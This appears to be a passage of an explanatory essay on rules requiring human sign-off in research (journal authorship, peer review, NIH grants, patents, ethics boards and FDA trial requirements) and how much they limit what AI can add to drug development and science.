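# Human sign-off requirements in research and how far they limit gains from AI

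## What human sign-off in research means

Human sign-off in research is a step at which a rule requires an identified person or group of people to approve the work or answer for it. Medical journals publish papers only under the names of human authors. A committee of people must agree before a company gives an untested drug to a volunteer. Most such rules are older than modern AI, and their writers assumed that humans would do the research as well as approve it. That assumption has weakened now that AI systems search the literature, write analysis code and design molecules. If these systems keep improving, approvals that used to take up a small part of a project could come to determine how fast it proceeds.

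Whether they do depends partly on where in a project the rules fall.

### One project, from idea to published trial

Suppose a small company wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and gives the search to an AI system. The system goes through papers and genetic data and proposes a protein to block. No rule requires a person to sign off on that choice, since anyone may propose a hypothesis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has stayed out of this stage. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug development leaves out early discovery, as Singh notes in *AI in drug discovery* (2026).

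The system then designs hundreds of molecules, and a laboratory makes and tests the best of them. People are still needed in the laboratory, mostly to keep the robots running. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes liquid-handling robots that do the transfers themselves while a technician loads plates, replaces tips and fixes faults.

Rules first require human involvement when the company tests the molecule in animals, which many countries allow only with a licence or a committee's approval, and when it applies for a patent. British and American patent law require a human inventor, so the company has to find an employee who contributed enough to count as the inventor.

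From here on, the rules require people at almost every step. Before giving the drug to anyone in the United States, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA, and someone signs it. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must approve research on people, and it reads the study plan and the consent form. At each hospital, a named investigator takes legal responsibility for the trial there. Licensed clinicians make the medical decisions.

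The trial then runs in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical lengths from the FDA of several months for phase 1, several months to two years for phase 2, and one to four years for phase 3. After the data are collected, an AI system might do the statistics and draft the paper in an afternoon. The journal still requires human authors who accept responsibility for the paper, and a human editor decides whether to publish it.

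Almost all the reserved steps in this story fall in its second half, while AI has sped up the first half most. The development of a real drug, rentosertib, has followed the same pattern. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug*, the company chose the compound as its preclinical candidate in February 2021, 18 months after its software first identified it, and began testing it in people the same year. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the time from project start to clinic as 30 months. Singh estimates that traditional methods would have needed three to four years to reach the candidate, so AI saved perhaps two. The phase 3 trial began only in July 2026, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches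 Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), so human testing had already taken about five years with the largest trial still ahead. The dates don't show how much of that time was spent on approvals, finding patients, observing them or raising money.

### Incapacity, rules and observation time

A research project slows down while a technician loads plates, an ethics board reads the study plan, or a patient waits a year to learn whether her lung function has declined. Discussions of AI and science often treat these delays as one problem, though they have different remedies.

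The technician is needed because of a **capability limit**, meaning that AI cannot yet do the step well enough. A better robot would remove the need for a person. The ethics board's approval is **human sign-off**, which a rule requires. Until somebody changed that rule, the board would still have to approve studies even if an AI system could review them perfectly. The patient's year is **required observation time**, the time a study must run for outcomes to appear in its participants. The patient would still have to wait even if AI could do every task and no rule required a person.

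In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions for research on AI itself. They list hard-to-automate tasks and time-intensive processes, such as training runs of three months or more, as separate frictions. Elsewhere, they name compliance with regulation as another reason even superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much.

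Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that the time needed to observe outcomes can be hard to shorten. It is a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had speculated that better-designed drugs would bring trials down to about a year. The essay uses osteoporosis as a counterexample. A rat model predicts the effect of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials succeed, against an average of about 57.8 percent across diseases. Even with such good predictions, those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because they measure fractures, which are rare. Amodei is partly right, since a trial of a drug with a much larger effect needs fewer fractures to show that it works, but the trial still has to run until those fractures occur.

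Rules do affect observation time in another way, because a regulator decides which outcome counts and some outcomes appear sooner than others. According to the same essay, the FDA accepts short-term surrogate endpoints (measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival) in roughly 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers, but only about half in solid tumours. For biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs, laboratory comparison can sometimes make a further efficacy trial in patients unnecessary, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. In both cases, the time is saved by changing the evidence a rule demands. Replacing the human signer with a machine while requiring the same evidence would save none of that time.

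Some delays fit none of these categories, such as the time it takes to recruit a thousand patients at ten hospitals or ship vials that must stay cold. Subtracting the time due to capability limits and observation from the length of a trial, then attributing the rest to regulation, therefore overstates how much the rules delay it.

### Why rules require a person

Nobody can sack an AI system, take away its professional licence or send it to prison, and it cannot compensate the people it harms. King concludes that responsibility has to stay with humans and institutions. In academic publishing, *AICID* (2026), a proposal for giving AI authors their own identifiers, similarly says that authors should stand behind their claims, correct errors and accept the consequences of misconduct. The philosophy journal *Ethics* requires authors to take full moral and legal responsibility for what they submit,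 and its editors may ban people who don't comply, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025).

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, excludes AI systems from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that they cannot, but argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024) that science doesn't require this of human authors either, because in a large collaboration often nobody can answer for the whole paper. He says journals could drop the criterion, keep it and substantially change their practice, or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. The Uppsala-based Ethics Blog reads the existing rule roughly as the third option, with an added duty to raise the alarm about suspicious work elsewhere in the study. Software could also raise an alarm, but it would be odd to punish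 it for failing to.

Punishment requires little more than a liable party, and a court can fine a company whose AI system did all the work. A rule that requires a person to *read* something needs a different justification, most obviously independent judgement. The members of an ethics board did not design the study and shouldn't profit from it, so they may see problems that the sponsor missed or preferred to ignore. Their review helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of whoever did the work. King warns that people and machines that rely on the same literature can share an error, in which case their agreement confirms nothing.

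When research involves people, the rules also exist to protect them. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (1964) adopted and has since revised, puts participants' rights and interests above the search for knowledge and makes physicians and other researchers responsible for protecting participants.

The remaining reason for human sign-off is public trust, which is the hardest to define. The Petrie-Flom Center essay calls FDA approval "a public judgment of safety and efficacy", which suggests that the value of approval depends partly on who grants it. King takes the stricter view that the public is right to trust institutions only where they are competent, transparent and accountable. On that view, a signature does harm if it reassures people when nobody has done any checking.

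Better AI would affect these reasons unevenly. The need for someone to punish would remain just as strong. The argument from independent judgement would weaken if a separate AI system caught more errors than a committee does. The argument from protection would weaken too, because participants need good checking more than they need human checking. How public trust would change is unclear.

### Substantive and nominal sign-off

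A person can take the blame for work they have never read, so a required signature does not guarantee that the signer examined the work. **Substantive sign-off** is approval given after examining the work, and **nominal sign-off** is approval given with little or no examination.

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that an author is substantively responsible for a scientific claim only if they have enough access to the reasons behind it to understand, justify and defend it. Approving the final text is not enough. The author should be able to reconstruct the reasoning, but need not have produced it without the machine. King, writing about automated laboratories, says an overseer needs adequate information, time, authority and competence to intervene. He adds that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process may create only an illusion of accountability.

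Both are arguments about what sign-off should be, and neither measures how often it falls short. It may fall short because people are prone to **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. King expects overseers to grow less vigilant after a long run of correct results. But he thinks requiring approval for every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable, and he would keep human authorisation for hazardous or irreversible steps.

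Complying with the same written rule can therefore take a lot of time or almost none. As far as the journal can tell, an author who skims an AI-written analysis has complied just as well as one who spends a week working through it.

### What a required step can limit

Measuring how much a sign-off rule limits the gains from AI requires a unit for what AI adds. A laboratory's number of **effective researchers** is the number of human researchers it would need to produce the same output without AI. If ten scientists with AI tools produce what forty would have produced without them, the laboratory has forty effective researchers.

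Writers on AI use the phrase, and similar ones, in slightly different ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) feeds growth in effective researchers into a model of technological progress. Chan and colleagues speak of an "effective R&D workforce", and estimate that one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's. Their estimate counts available labour. A count based on output would be lower whenever something other than labour is scarce, such as a required approval. The amount of labour is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the response of research effort to more capable AI as the hardest of its three terms to measure, and recommends randomised trials.

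A required approval can limit output in two ways. The first is a **throughput limit**, a ceiling on the number of outputs a year, set by the human hours each approval takes and the number of eligible people. Suppose an ethics board's members have 1,200 hours a year in total, and each study takes ten of those hours. The board can approve 120 studies a year. If AI helps scientists prepare 500, the other 380 will not be approved that year. Adding members would raise the limit, and so would nominal sign-off. At one hour per study, the same board could approve 1,200.

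If the board instead had as many members as it needed, but every decision took six weeks, all 500 studies would go ahead six weeks late and the yearly total would hardly fall. This is a **delay limit**, a minimum time for each project set by the wait for approval. It matters most when each study depends on the result of the one before. Ten studies in a row would spend sixty weeks waiting, even if an AI system analysed each result and planned the next study overnight. Running more projects in parallel can compensate for a delay limit, but not for a throughput limit.

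In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a board with too many submissions builds up a queue, and applicants see only a longer wait.

Neither effect is unique to rules. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), decisions that an AI system's prior knowledge doesn't cover need human judgement, and they form a serial part of the task that automating the rest can't shrink. This limit comes from the AI's capability, but the arithmetic is similar. A shortage of something other than reviewers' time can also limit output. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI biology company Bioptimus and so has an interest in the matter, says in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that the work before trials used to take five to seven years and now takes less than two, and that too many candidates will reach trials as a result. He describes a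 shortage of patients, which faster ethics review would not relieve.

### The instruments, from norm to statute

The rules that require a person differ a good deal in formal force. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What a breach can bring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community norm | A profession, often without a written text | Loss of reputation | A group leader vouches for her group's results |
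| Journal or funder policy | Editors, publishers, grant-givers | Rejection, retraction, a ban, loss of a grant | Only humans on the author list |
| Agency guidance | A regulator, without binding force | No direct penalty, but a harder time with the regulator | The FDA's draft guidance on AI |
| Regulation | A regulator or ministry, under powers from a statute | A halted trial, a disqualified investigator | Ethics-board approval before a drug trial |
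| Statute | A legislature | Whatever the courts can impose, including loss of a patent | A human inventor on a patent |

A rule's formal force is a poor guide to how much it constrains researchers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) cannot fine anyone. But its *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that authors should not list AI as an author and that humans are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of AI-assisted content. Researchers who want to publish in a journal that follows this guidance have little choice but to comply. The Declaration of Helsinki is a professional body's statement of principle, but few doctors would feel free to ignore it.

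The kind of force a rule has is probably a better guide to who can change it, and how. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added its section on AI in a routine update announced in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Changing a statute requires a legislature. No one has the power to amend a norm, so people can only argue about it, as Schuklenk (2026) does in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*.

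Two questions remain. How much do the rules limit what AI can add to research, beyond the limits set by what AI cannot do and by the time observations take? And how easily do the rules change once they start to hold research back?

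## The written rules on authorship, peer review and patents

The rules on authorship, peer review and patents differ widely in how much they require of people. Some require only a name, others require the named person to check the work, and a few require that person to have done part of it. If a rule requires a scientist to have thought of the central idea herself, reading the work afterwards does not satisfy it.

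### The four criteria for authorship

Many medical journals follow the definition of an author in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have done all of the following:

1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
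3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

AI systems already analyse data and draft text, the kind of work that the first two criteria describe, and Levy notes that a human who did as much would often earn co-authorship. A chatbot can also type that it approves the final version and agrees to be accountable, but nobody can hold it to that, which is why ICMJE excludes chatbots. So AI clearly fails the fourth criterion, accountability, and it also fails the third, approval, if approval must bind whoever gives it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) adds that an AI system is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare or deny a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

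The requirement to contribute may also rule out the human as an author. Suppose an AI system picks a question, analyses public data, interprets the results and writes the paper. A professor then reads it critically, approves it and accepts responsibility. She has met three of the criteria, but it is doubtful that she has contributed substantially to the research, since ICMJE does not count general supervision or raising money. On a strict reading, the paper has no eligible author, because the AI system cannot take responsibility for it and the professor did too little of the research.

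She can probably repair this by working through and interpreting the data herself, which would satisfy the first criterion. That takes longer than reading the paper but far less time than doing the study. The journal is also unlikely to check. ICMJE makes the authors collectively responsible for deciding who qualifies, and sends unresolved disputes to their institution instead of the editor.

### What Section V adds

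In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI, Section V, which deals mainly with disclosure and checking. Authors should tell the journal at submission which tools they used and for what. They should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and use the methods section to describe any AI use in data collection, analysis or figures. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source.

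Disclosing AI use takes minutes, while meeting the duty to "carefully review and edit" AI-generated content could take days. As written, that duty requires substantive sign-off, but ICMJE sets no standard for how much checking is enough and doesn't ask authors for evidence that they did any. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI use and warns that some may not admit it.

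The rules penalize concealment more clearly than careless reading. Under Section V, failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the editor then starts an inquiry, considers informing the author's institution and funders, and may publish an expression of concern. If an investigation proves misconduct, the journal retracts the paper. If the paper was fraudulent, editors may also ask the institution to vouch for the author's earlier work, or retract that work too. An author who discloses the AI system but only skims its output has broken the duty to review, but nobody will know unless an error comes to light.

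### How other publishers compare

The bar on AI authors is much the same outside medicine. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, restricts authorship to humans in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Elsevier does the same in *Generative AI policies for journals*, as does the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*. The *Science* journals kept their bar on AI authors when they dropped an earlier ban on AI-written text, a change Times Higher Education covered in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). arXiv, the repository where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, also kept the bar on AI authors, in a policy reproduced by UKSG, an association of librarians and publishers.

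| Rule-maker | What authors disclose | What they answer for | Express duty to check AI output | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | The tool and how they used it | The whole manuscript, including parts AI produced | No | Liability for a breach of publication ethics |
| Springer Nature | Research uses in the methods, plus a declaration | Originality, accuracy and integrity | Yes | An integrity inquiry |
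| *Science* journals, as of November 2023 | Uses in the cover letter and acknowledgements | The accuracy of the work | Yes | Rejection |
| arXiv, per UKSG | Significant use, by the standards of the field | All the contents, each author individually | No | A warning or suspension |
| Elsevier | The tool, its purpose and the extent of oversight | The contents of the work | Yes, with records | Rejection, for instance over invented references |
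| Royal Society | Which elements AI generated | The correctness of all material | No | Rejection or retraction |

arXiv's rule resembles what lawyers call strict liability. Authors need not show that they read anything, but each of them answers for every error, however it got there. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, cited this responsibility when he warned of one-year bans for unchecked AI output, as Research Information reported, and CERN Courier describes the bans as enforcement of existing policy. A rule like this gets people to check only if they expect someone to notice when they haven't.

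Elsevier comes closest to asking for proof that authors checked AI output. It advises them to keep prompts, outputs and evidence of their own review, such as tracked changes, and editors can request documentation. But it also supplies a standard declaration that an author can complete in a few seconds by filling in the tool and the reason for using it. The preset wording states that the authors reviewed the content "as needed" and take full responsibility.

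The publishers differ most over how much of the thinking an author may leave to AI. The Royal Society is the strictest. It does not allow AI to replace "key researcher tasks" such as producing insights, interpreting data or drawing conclusions, although authors may use it to predict protein structures. Most of the others require only that people take responsibility for the research. If researchers followed the Royal Society's rule to the letter, a person would have to interpret the data for every paper, and better AI would save no time on that part of the work.

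Elsevier is more permissive about methods. Authors may use AI in study design, coding and data analysis if they describe its use in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Elsevier still expects the manuscript to reflect the authors' own analysis and interpretation, and it's hard to see how authors could meet that expectation if they delegated both to AI.

*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Green uses, such as polishing language and cleaning data, are permitted. Amber uses, such as recommending statistical tests or looking for patterns in exploratory data, require human oversight and disclosure. Red uses are forbidden, and include generating hypotheses or conclusions "and presenting them as human-derived", and generating core research reasoning without disclosure. An author who openly credits a hypothesis to an AI system seems to violate neither of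 these prohibitions. But the same framework says AI must not determine conclusions, and Springer Nature's guidance tells authors not to use AI to interpret data or write entire manuscripts. These texts do not make clear whether a journal would accept a largely automated study that was honestly reported.

Journal editors disagree about how researchers should be allowed to use AI. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of statistics and medical editors held in August 2026. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, had reservations about letting AI generate research ideas. Jun Yan of the *Journal of Data Science* would allow it, but his co-editor preferred limits. *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, permits AI in research with full disclosure but bars it from drafting opinion articles, letters and replies to reviewers.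 The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI-specific policy.

### Does accountability rule out an AI author?

Editors usually argue that an AI system cannot be an author because an author must be able to answer for the paper, and an AI system cannot. This rules out AI authorship of a paper with no human author. Keeping AI off a list that also includes humans requires the stronger premise that *every* author must be able to answer for the paper. If one accountable author were enough, a human could vouch for the work and the AI system could be listed as a co-author.

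Levy uses large collaborations to object to this stronger premise. The person who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and some scientific models have developed over so many years that nobody can now answer for them. A defender of ICMJE might reply that its fourth criterion requires only a commitment to see that questions get investigated. Levy finds this reading too weak, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could meet it.

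Levy seems right about human authors, but that doesn't make AI eligible for authorship. If each author had to answer only for their own contribution, AI would still be excluded, as he accepts, because it cannot answer for any part of the work. It could qualify only if journals stopped requiring authors to be accountable.

COPE's legal points carry less weight when an author list includes both humans and AI, because a human co-author could sign the licence and declare any financial tie to the AI company. In Bioethics Today's *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, a group of bioethics editors defends the ban on AI authorship more frankly. They present it as a stipulation that authorship belongs to full members of the moral community, and justify it by their journals' aim of building a community of people who think responsibly about ethical questions. This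 would exclude AI even if someone found a way to hold it liable, but it is less persuasive for a journal whose readers mainly want to know whether a drug works.

Accountability, then, supports requiring a human to vouch for each paper. The ban on naming AI beside that human needs a further reason, such as the one the bioethics editors give. The ban hardly affects the pace of research, since a laboratory doesn't produce more papers by listing a machine as an author. The pace depends on what humans must do to be listed. The editors on the statistics panel repeatedly asked whether the named authors understood the work, verified it, made an identifiable contribution and could answer for every claim. Meeting those demands would take significant time on each paper. Yan and colleagues report that when an audience member asked who should get the credit if a powerful system produced correct and creative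 research, the panel had no settled answer.

### Peer review

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and *JCI Insight* do not let reviewers use AI at all. Jackson, Williams and colleagues explain why in a November 2026 editorial. The ban predates the editorial, but the requirement that authors include an AI disclosure statement is recent.

Much of the editors' case concerns confidentiality. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript shares unpublished work with a company that may train its models on it. The editors mention two recent disputes: a biologist who had used Claude questioned the basis of Anthropic's claim to have discovered a group of enzymes with it, and a mathematician alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Both companies deny it. The editors also reject private and local models, because a manuscript might still influence what the tool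 later produces for the reviewer's own research and a journal cannot verify which tool a reviewer used.

Better technology could answer some of these worries. A model that provably kept no data would remove the risk of leaks, and a journal could host it for reviewers so that editors knew which tool they had used. This would not address the reason that Jackson and colleagues call perhaps the most important. They want the reviewer's own opinion, formed from experience, and could run an AI review themselves if they wanted one. This argument from independent judgement holds up fairly well, because three reviewers who consult the same model may all give the editor the same opinion. It doesn't show that an AI review would be worse than a human one, and the editors don't claim to have tested that. The journals apply the same prohibition to their own editors when assessing manuscripts, although they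 do use software to look for duplicated or manipulated images. The editorial sets out no penalty for reviewers who break the rule, and a journal can do little to penalise a volunteer beyond not asking them to review again.

Other publishers allow some use. In *Use of AI by Reviewers*, ICMJE leaves the choice to each journal and tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission, and to disclose what they used. Elsevier's reviewers may use private tools to improve the wording of a report or search for background literature, but may not upload any part of the manuscript. Springer Nature goes further, saying that limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable in a secure or institutionally approved tool. In *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers*, the open-access publisher Frontiers tells reviewers to use AI if they can answer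 yes to four questions about oversight, policy, what they may put into the tool, and verification. It argues that policy must catch up because most reviewers already use AI, a figure from its own white paper. Frontiers advertises itself as "AI-native", so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Even publishers that allow some use of AI in peer review require a person to evaluate the paper. Springer Nature lists delegating a review to a language model among its "red" uses. AI can therefore reduce the hours a reviewer spends on each paper, but a journal that needs two reviews still has to find two people.

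### Grant applications at the NIH

In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued a notice forbidding its peer reviewers to use AI to analyse grant applications. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* identifies this as the most explicit restriction among federal funders. Reviewers must sign a confidentiality agreement that covers AI tools, and NIH can dismiss a reviewer who breaks it and notify their institution. Under the ban, only a person may examine an application, but the signed agreement does not show how carefully the reviewer read the application.

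In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat a grant application as the applicant's original work if AI had substantially developed it or any section of it. Applicants may still use AI for limited help. If NIH detects a violation after making an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, disallow costs, and suspend or terminate the grant. Submitting a section that AI substantially developed breaks the rule even if the applicant has checked it carefully, because the rule is based on who developed the text and ideas.

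The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications a calendar year. NIH had seen one investigator submit more than 40 in a single round. Under the limit, a department with 50 principal investigators can send at most 300 applications a year, however quickly AI drafts them. This probably does little harm to science. NIH said that few applications came from people who exceeded six a year, and its budget would have limited the number of grants anyway.

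### What a human must contribute to a patent

American patent law excludes AI inventors because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held means a natural person in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had filed two applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor, and the court upheld the patent office's refusal of both. It did not decide how the law applies when a person invents something with AI's help.

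The patent office addressed that question in February 2024 guidance, which borrowed the test courts use when several people claim to have invented something together. A person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution also had to be significant relative to the whole invention and do more than explain what the field already knew. Posing a problem to an AI system, or owning or supervising the system, was not enough. But a person might qualify by constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution, or by building the system to solve a specific problem.

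In November 2025 the office replaced this guidance. It now treats AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the joint-inventor test only when more than one person is involved. A person working alone with AI must meet the ordinary standard of conception by forming in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete and working invention.

The new approach removes the need to weigh the human share of the work against the machine's, but conception is a demanding test if taken literally. Suppose the AI system at the company that wants a drug for scarred lungs proposes a molecule that no employee had imagined. A chemist who reads the output now has a complete idea of the molecule, but she got it from the machine. If a colleague had told her about it, the colleague would be the inventor. If the system is only equipment, reading its output may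 be like reading a result off an instrument, in which case she can claim the invention. Otherwise the molecule may have no inventor, just as the fully automated paper had no eligible author. The replacement guidance does not settle which view is right.

Patent law does not require the inventor to check the AI system's work. She signs a declaration that she believes herself to be an original inventor, and the patent office normally presumes that the application names the right people. A knowingly false declaration is punishable by up to five years in prison. The company's greater risk is losing the patent. A court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor unless the owner corrects it, which is impossible if no human qualifies as an inventor. A rival that wants to sell copies has a strong incentive to investigate, even years later, who first thought of the molecule. The company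 could still test the drug without a patent, but it would have much less reason to pay for the trials.

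## The written rules on ethics boards, clinical trials and licensed work

Journals require human sign-off after the research is done, but the law on clinical trials requires most of it beforehand, so a missing approval prevents the research. The company with a drug for scarred lungs can test a molecule that no human invented, but several people must take responsibility for the trial before a volunteer receives it.

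These laws seldom state that the responsible party must be human, but their wording can still require it. American drug law uses "person" for companies as well as people, and "individual" for people alone, the same word that kept DABUS from being named an inventor. A regulator would probably have to amend a rule that requires an "individual" or a member of a licensed profession before software could take the role, but a waiver or new guidance might be enough if the rule only implies a human.

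### Animal and safety studies

An American company first encounters these rules when it tests on animals. The Animal Welfare Act requires a committee of at least three people to review the work. One must be a veterinarian, and another must have no other tie to the institution. The Act doesn't cover rats and mice bred for research, but institutions that take Public Health Service money must have a committee of at least five people review studies on those animals. American law sets no deadline for these reviews, whereas an EU directive gives national authorities 40 working days to decide on a project, and up to 15 more if the project is complex.

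Safety studies done to support an application to the FDA also need a study director. The FDA's good laboratory practice rules define the director as an individual and require suitable education, training and experience. The director is responsible for conducting the study and interpreting the results, and signs the final report. An AI system could examine every tissue slide and draft the whole report, but the director would still be responsible for the report's conclusions.

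The company's IND must then give the names and qualifications of the people who evaluated the animal and laboratory studies and concluded that the human trial was reasonably safe to begin. This rule is in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the US government's online text of the IND rules as of June 2026. The people named must have reached the conclusion themselves, so putting a toxicologist's name on an AI system's assessment would not satisfy the rule as written.

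### Thirty days at the FDA

The sponsor (here, the company) or its representative signs the IND's cover sheet. The signer needs no scientific qualification. A signer who neither lives nor has a place of business in the United States needs a countersignature from someone who does. The sheet also lists the people who will monitor the trial and review safety information.

No one at the FDA has to sign anything for the trial to go ahead. The IND takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold or lets the trial start sooner. Under FDA rules, the trial can then begin even if no one at the agency has reviewed the application. The wait therefore delays each trial but doesn't limit how many can start. If AI tripled the number of applications, the agency would have to review them less carefully, hire more reviewers or order more holds.

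Once a company has fully responded to the objections behind a hold, the FDA has 30 days to answer, but the company must wait for that answer even if the agency misses the deadline. The director of the reviewing division, or someone acting on the director's behalf, issues the hold order. Studies in emergency medicine that enrol patients who cannot consent also need the FDA's written authorisation before they start.

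The 30-day wait applies to the IND as a whole. Under the eCFR, a later study of the same drug can begin once the company has submitted its protocol (the detailed study plan) to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it, in either order. A company running ten studies in sequence under one IND would normally go through the FDA's 30-day wait only once, but would need ethics board approval for each study.

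Even some changes within a study need no new approval if the sponsor plans for them. The rules encourage sponsors of phase 2 and 3 trials to build alternatives into the protocol, such as switching patients to another therapy if they don't respond to the first. An AI system could presumably choose among these alternatives as data came in, provided the approved protocol described how. This may be where the trial rules leave the most room for AI, because people would approve one plan in advance instead of each decision under it. An unplanned dose increase would still need a protocol amendment and the board's approval, unless it was needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

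### Who sits on an ethics board

A company can send its study to an ethics board during the FDA's 30-day review of its investigational new drug application (IND). Recruitment must wait until the IND takes effect, even if the board has already approved the study, according to *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* by Advarra, a company that runs ethics boards commercially.

Two sets of American rules govern ethics boards. The FDA's rules, in eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, cover trials of the products it regulates, whoever funds the trial. The Common Rule covers human research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise make subject to it. Its current version comes from a revision in Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). A federally funded drug trial usually has to satisfy both sets of rules.

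Both sets of rules require a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science, at least one with nonscientific matters, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. The FDA also forbids a board drawn from a single profession. Together, the members must have the professional competence to review the research, but neither set of rules requires a doctor. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but can't take part in the review.

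An ethics board must meet to review a study that carries more than minimal risk. A majority of its members must attend, including one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must approve the study. A board of five can therefore meet with three members, and two of them can approve the study.

Under the expedited procedure, one person, either the board's chair or an experienced member whom the chair designates, can approve minimal-risk research of certain listed kinds or a minor change to an approved study. OHRP's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003), guidance from the federal office that oversees the Common Rule, confirms that the reviewer must be a member of the board. Only a full meeting of the board can reject a study.

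Neither set of rules gives a board a deadline or a minimum time to spend on a study. Boards must review an FDA-regulated trial again at least once a year. The Common Rule normally does not require this yearly review for studies that qualify for the expedited procedure or have only data analysis left (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

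### Could software do the board's work?

The rules regulate who decides and leave the clerical work to the institution, so software may lawfully do nearly all the preparation. It could check a consent form for missing information, compare the protocol with earlier studies and draft the board's questions.

It is probably also lawful for an AI system to recommend a decision. Both sets of rules let a board invite outside experts, who may assist but not vote. Members who read an AI system's recommendation would be in much the same position as members who heard from one of these experts. They must still determine for themselves that the study meets the criteria for approval, including that its risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that its selection of participants is fair. Members who adopted a recommendation without reading it would arguably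 not have made that determination.

That would be hard to prove. The eCFR requires an FDA-regulated board to keep minutes that record attendance, votes, the reasons for any changes the board required and a summary of disputed issues. If no one disputed anything, the minutes may look the same whether the review was careful or careless.

Software can't vote on an ethics board. Neither set of rules defines a member as a human being, but their requirements for members imply it. The institution must list members by name, with their earned degrees, professional experience and any employment relationship with it, and the FDA's rules require it to make every nondiscriminatory effort to avoid a board of only men or only women. A lawyer might explain away any one of these details, but together they leave little doubt. An institution that tried a software board would also be taking a large risk, since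 the FDA can disqualify a board or refuse to consider data from trials the board approved.

The agencies have more freedom to experiment than the institutions do. At a sponsor's request, the FDA may waive any of its ethics-board requirements, including review itself, for a single study or a class of studies. Heads of agencies under the Common Rule can waive its provisions if the replacement procedure fits the Belmont Report's principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They must normally publish their reasons. So an agency might be able to let software review some class of low-risk studies without rewriting the regulation. But it could not waive a statute, and the Public Health Service Act requires institutions that receive research funding under the Act to have an ethics board.

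The Common Rule exempts some research on people from board review, including many surveys and interviews, research on publicly available records, and brief, harmless experiments with consenting adults, such as playing an online game. The conditions mostly concern whether anyone could identify the participants or harm them by disclosing their answers. HHS's text doesn't specify who decides that a study is exempt, except in some categories involving identifiable information, where a board member must check the protections. On its face, the rule would let an institution give most exemption decisions to software. In 2015 the government proposed an online tool for making these decisions, but it left the tool out of the final rule.

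An AI system could therefore analyse thousands of public datasets without being held up by an ethics board. Drug trials still need ethics review, because the FDA exempts little beyond emergency use of a treatment, tests of ordinary food and studies that began before July 1981.

### The investigator's signed commitment

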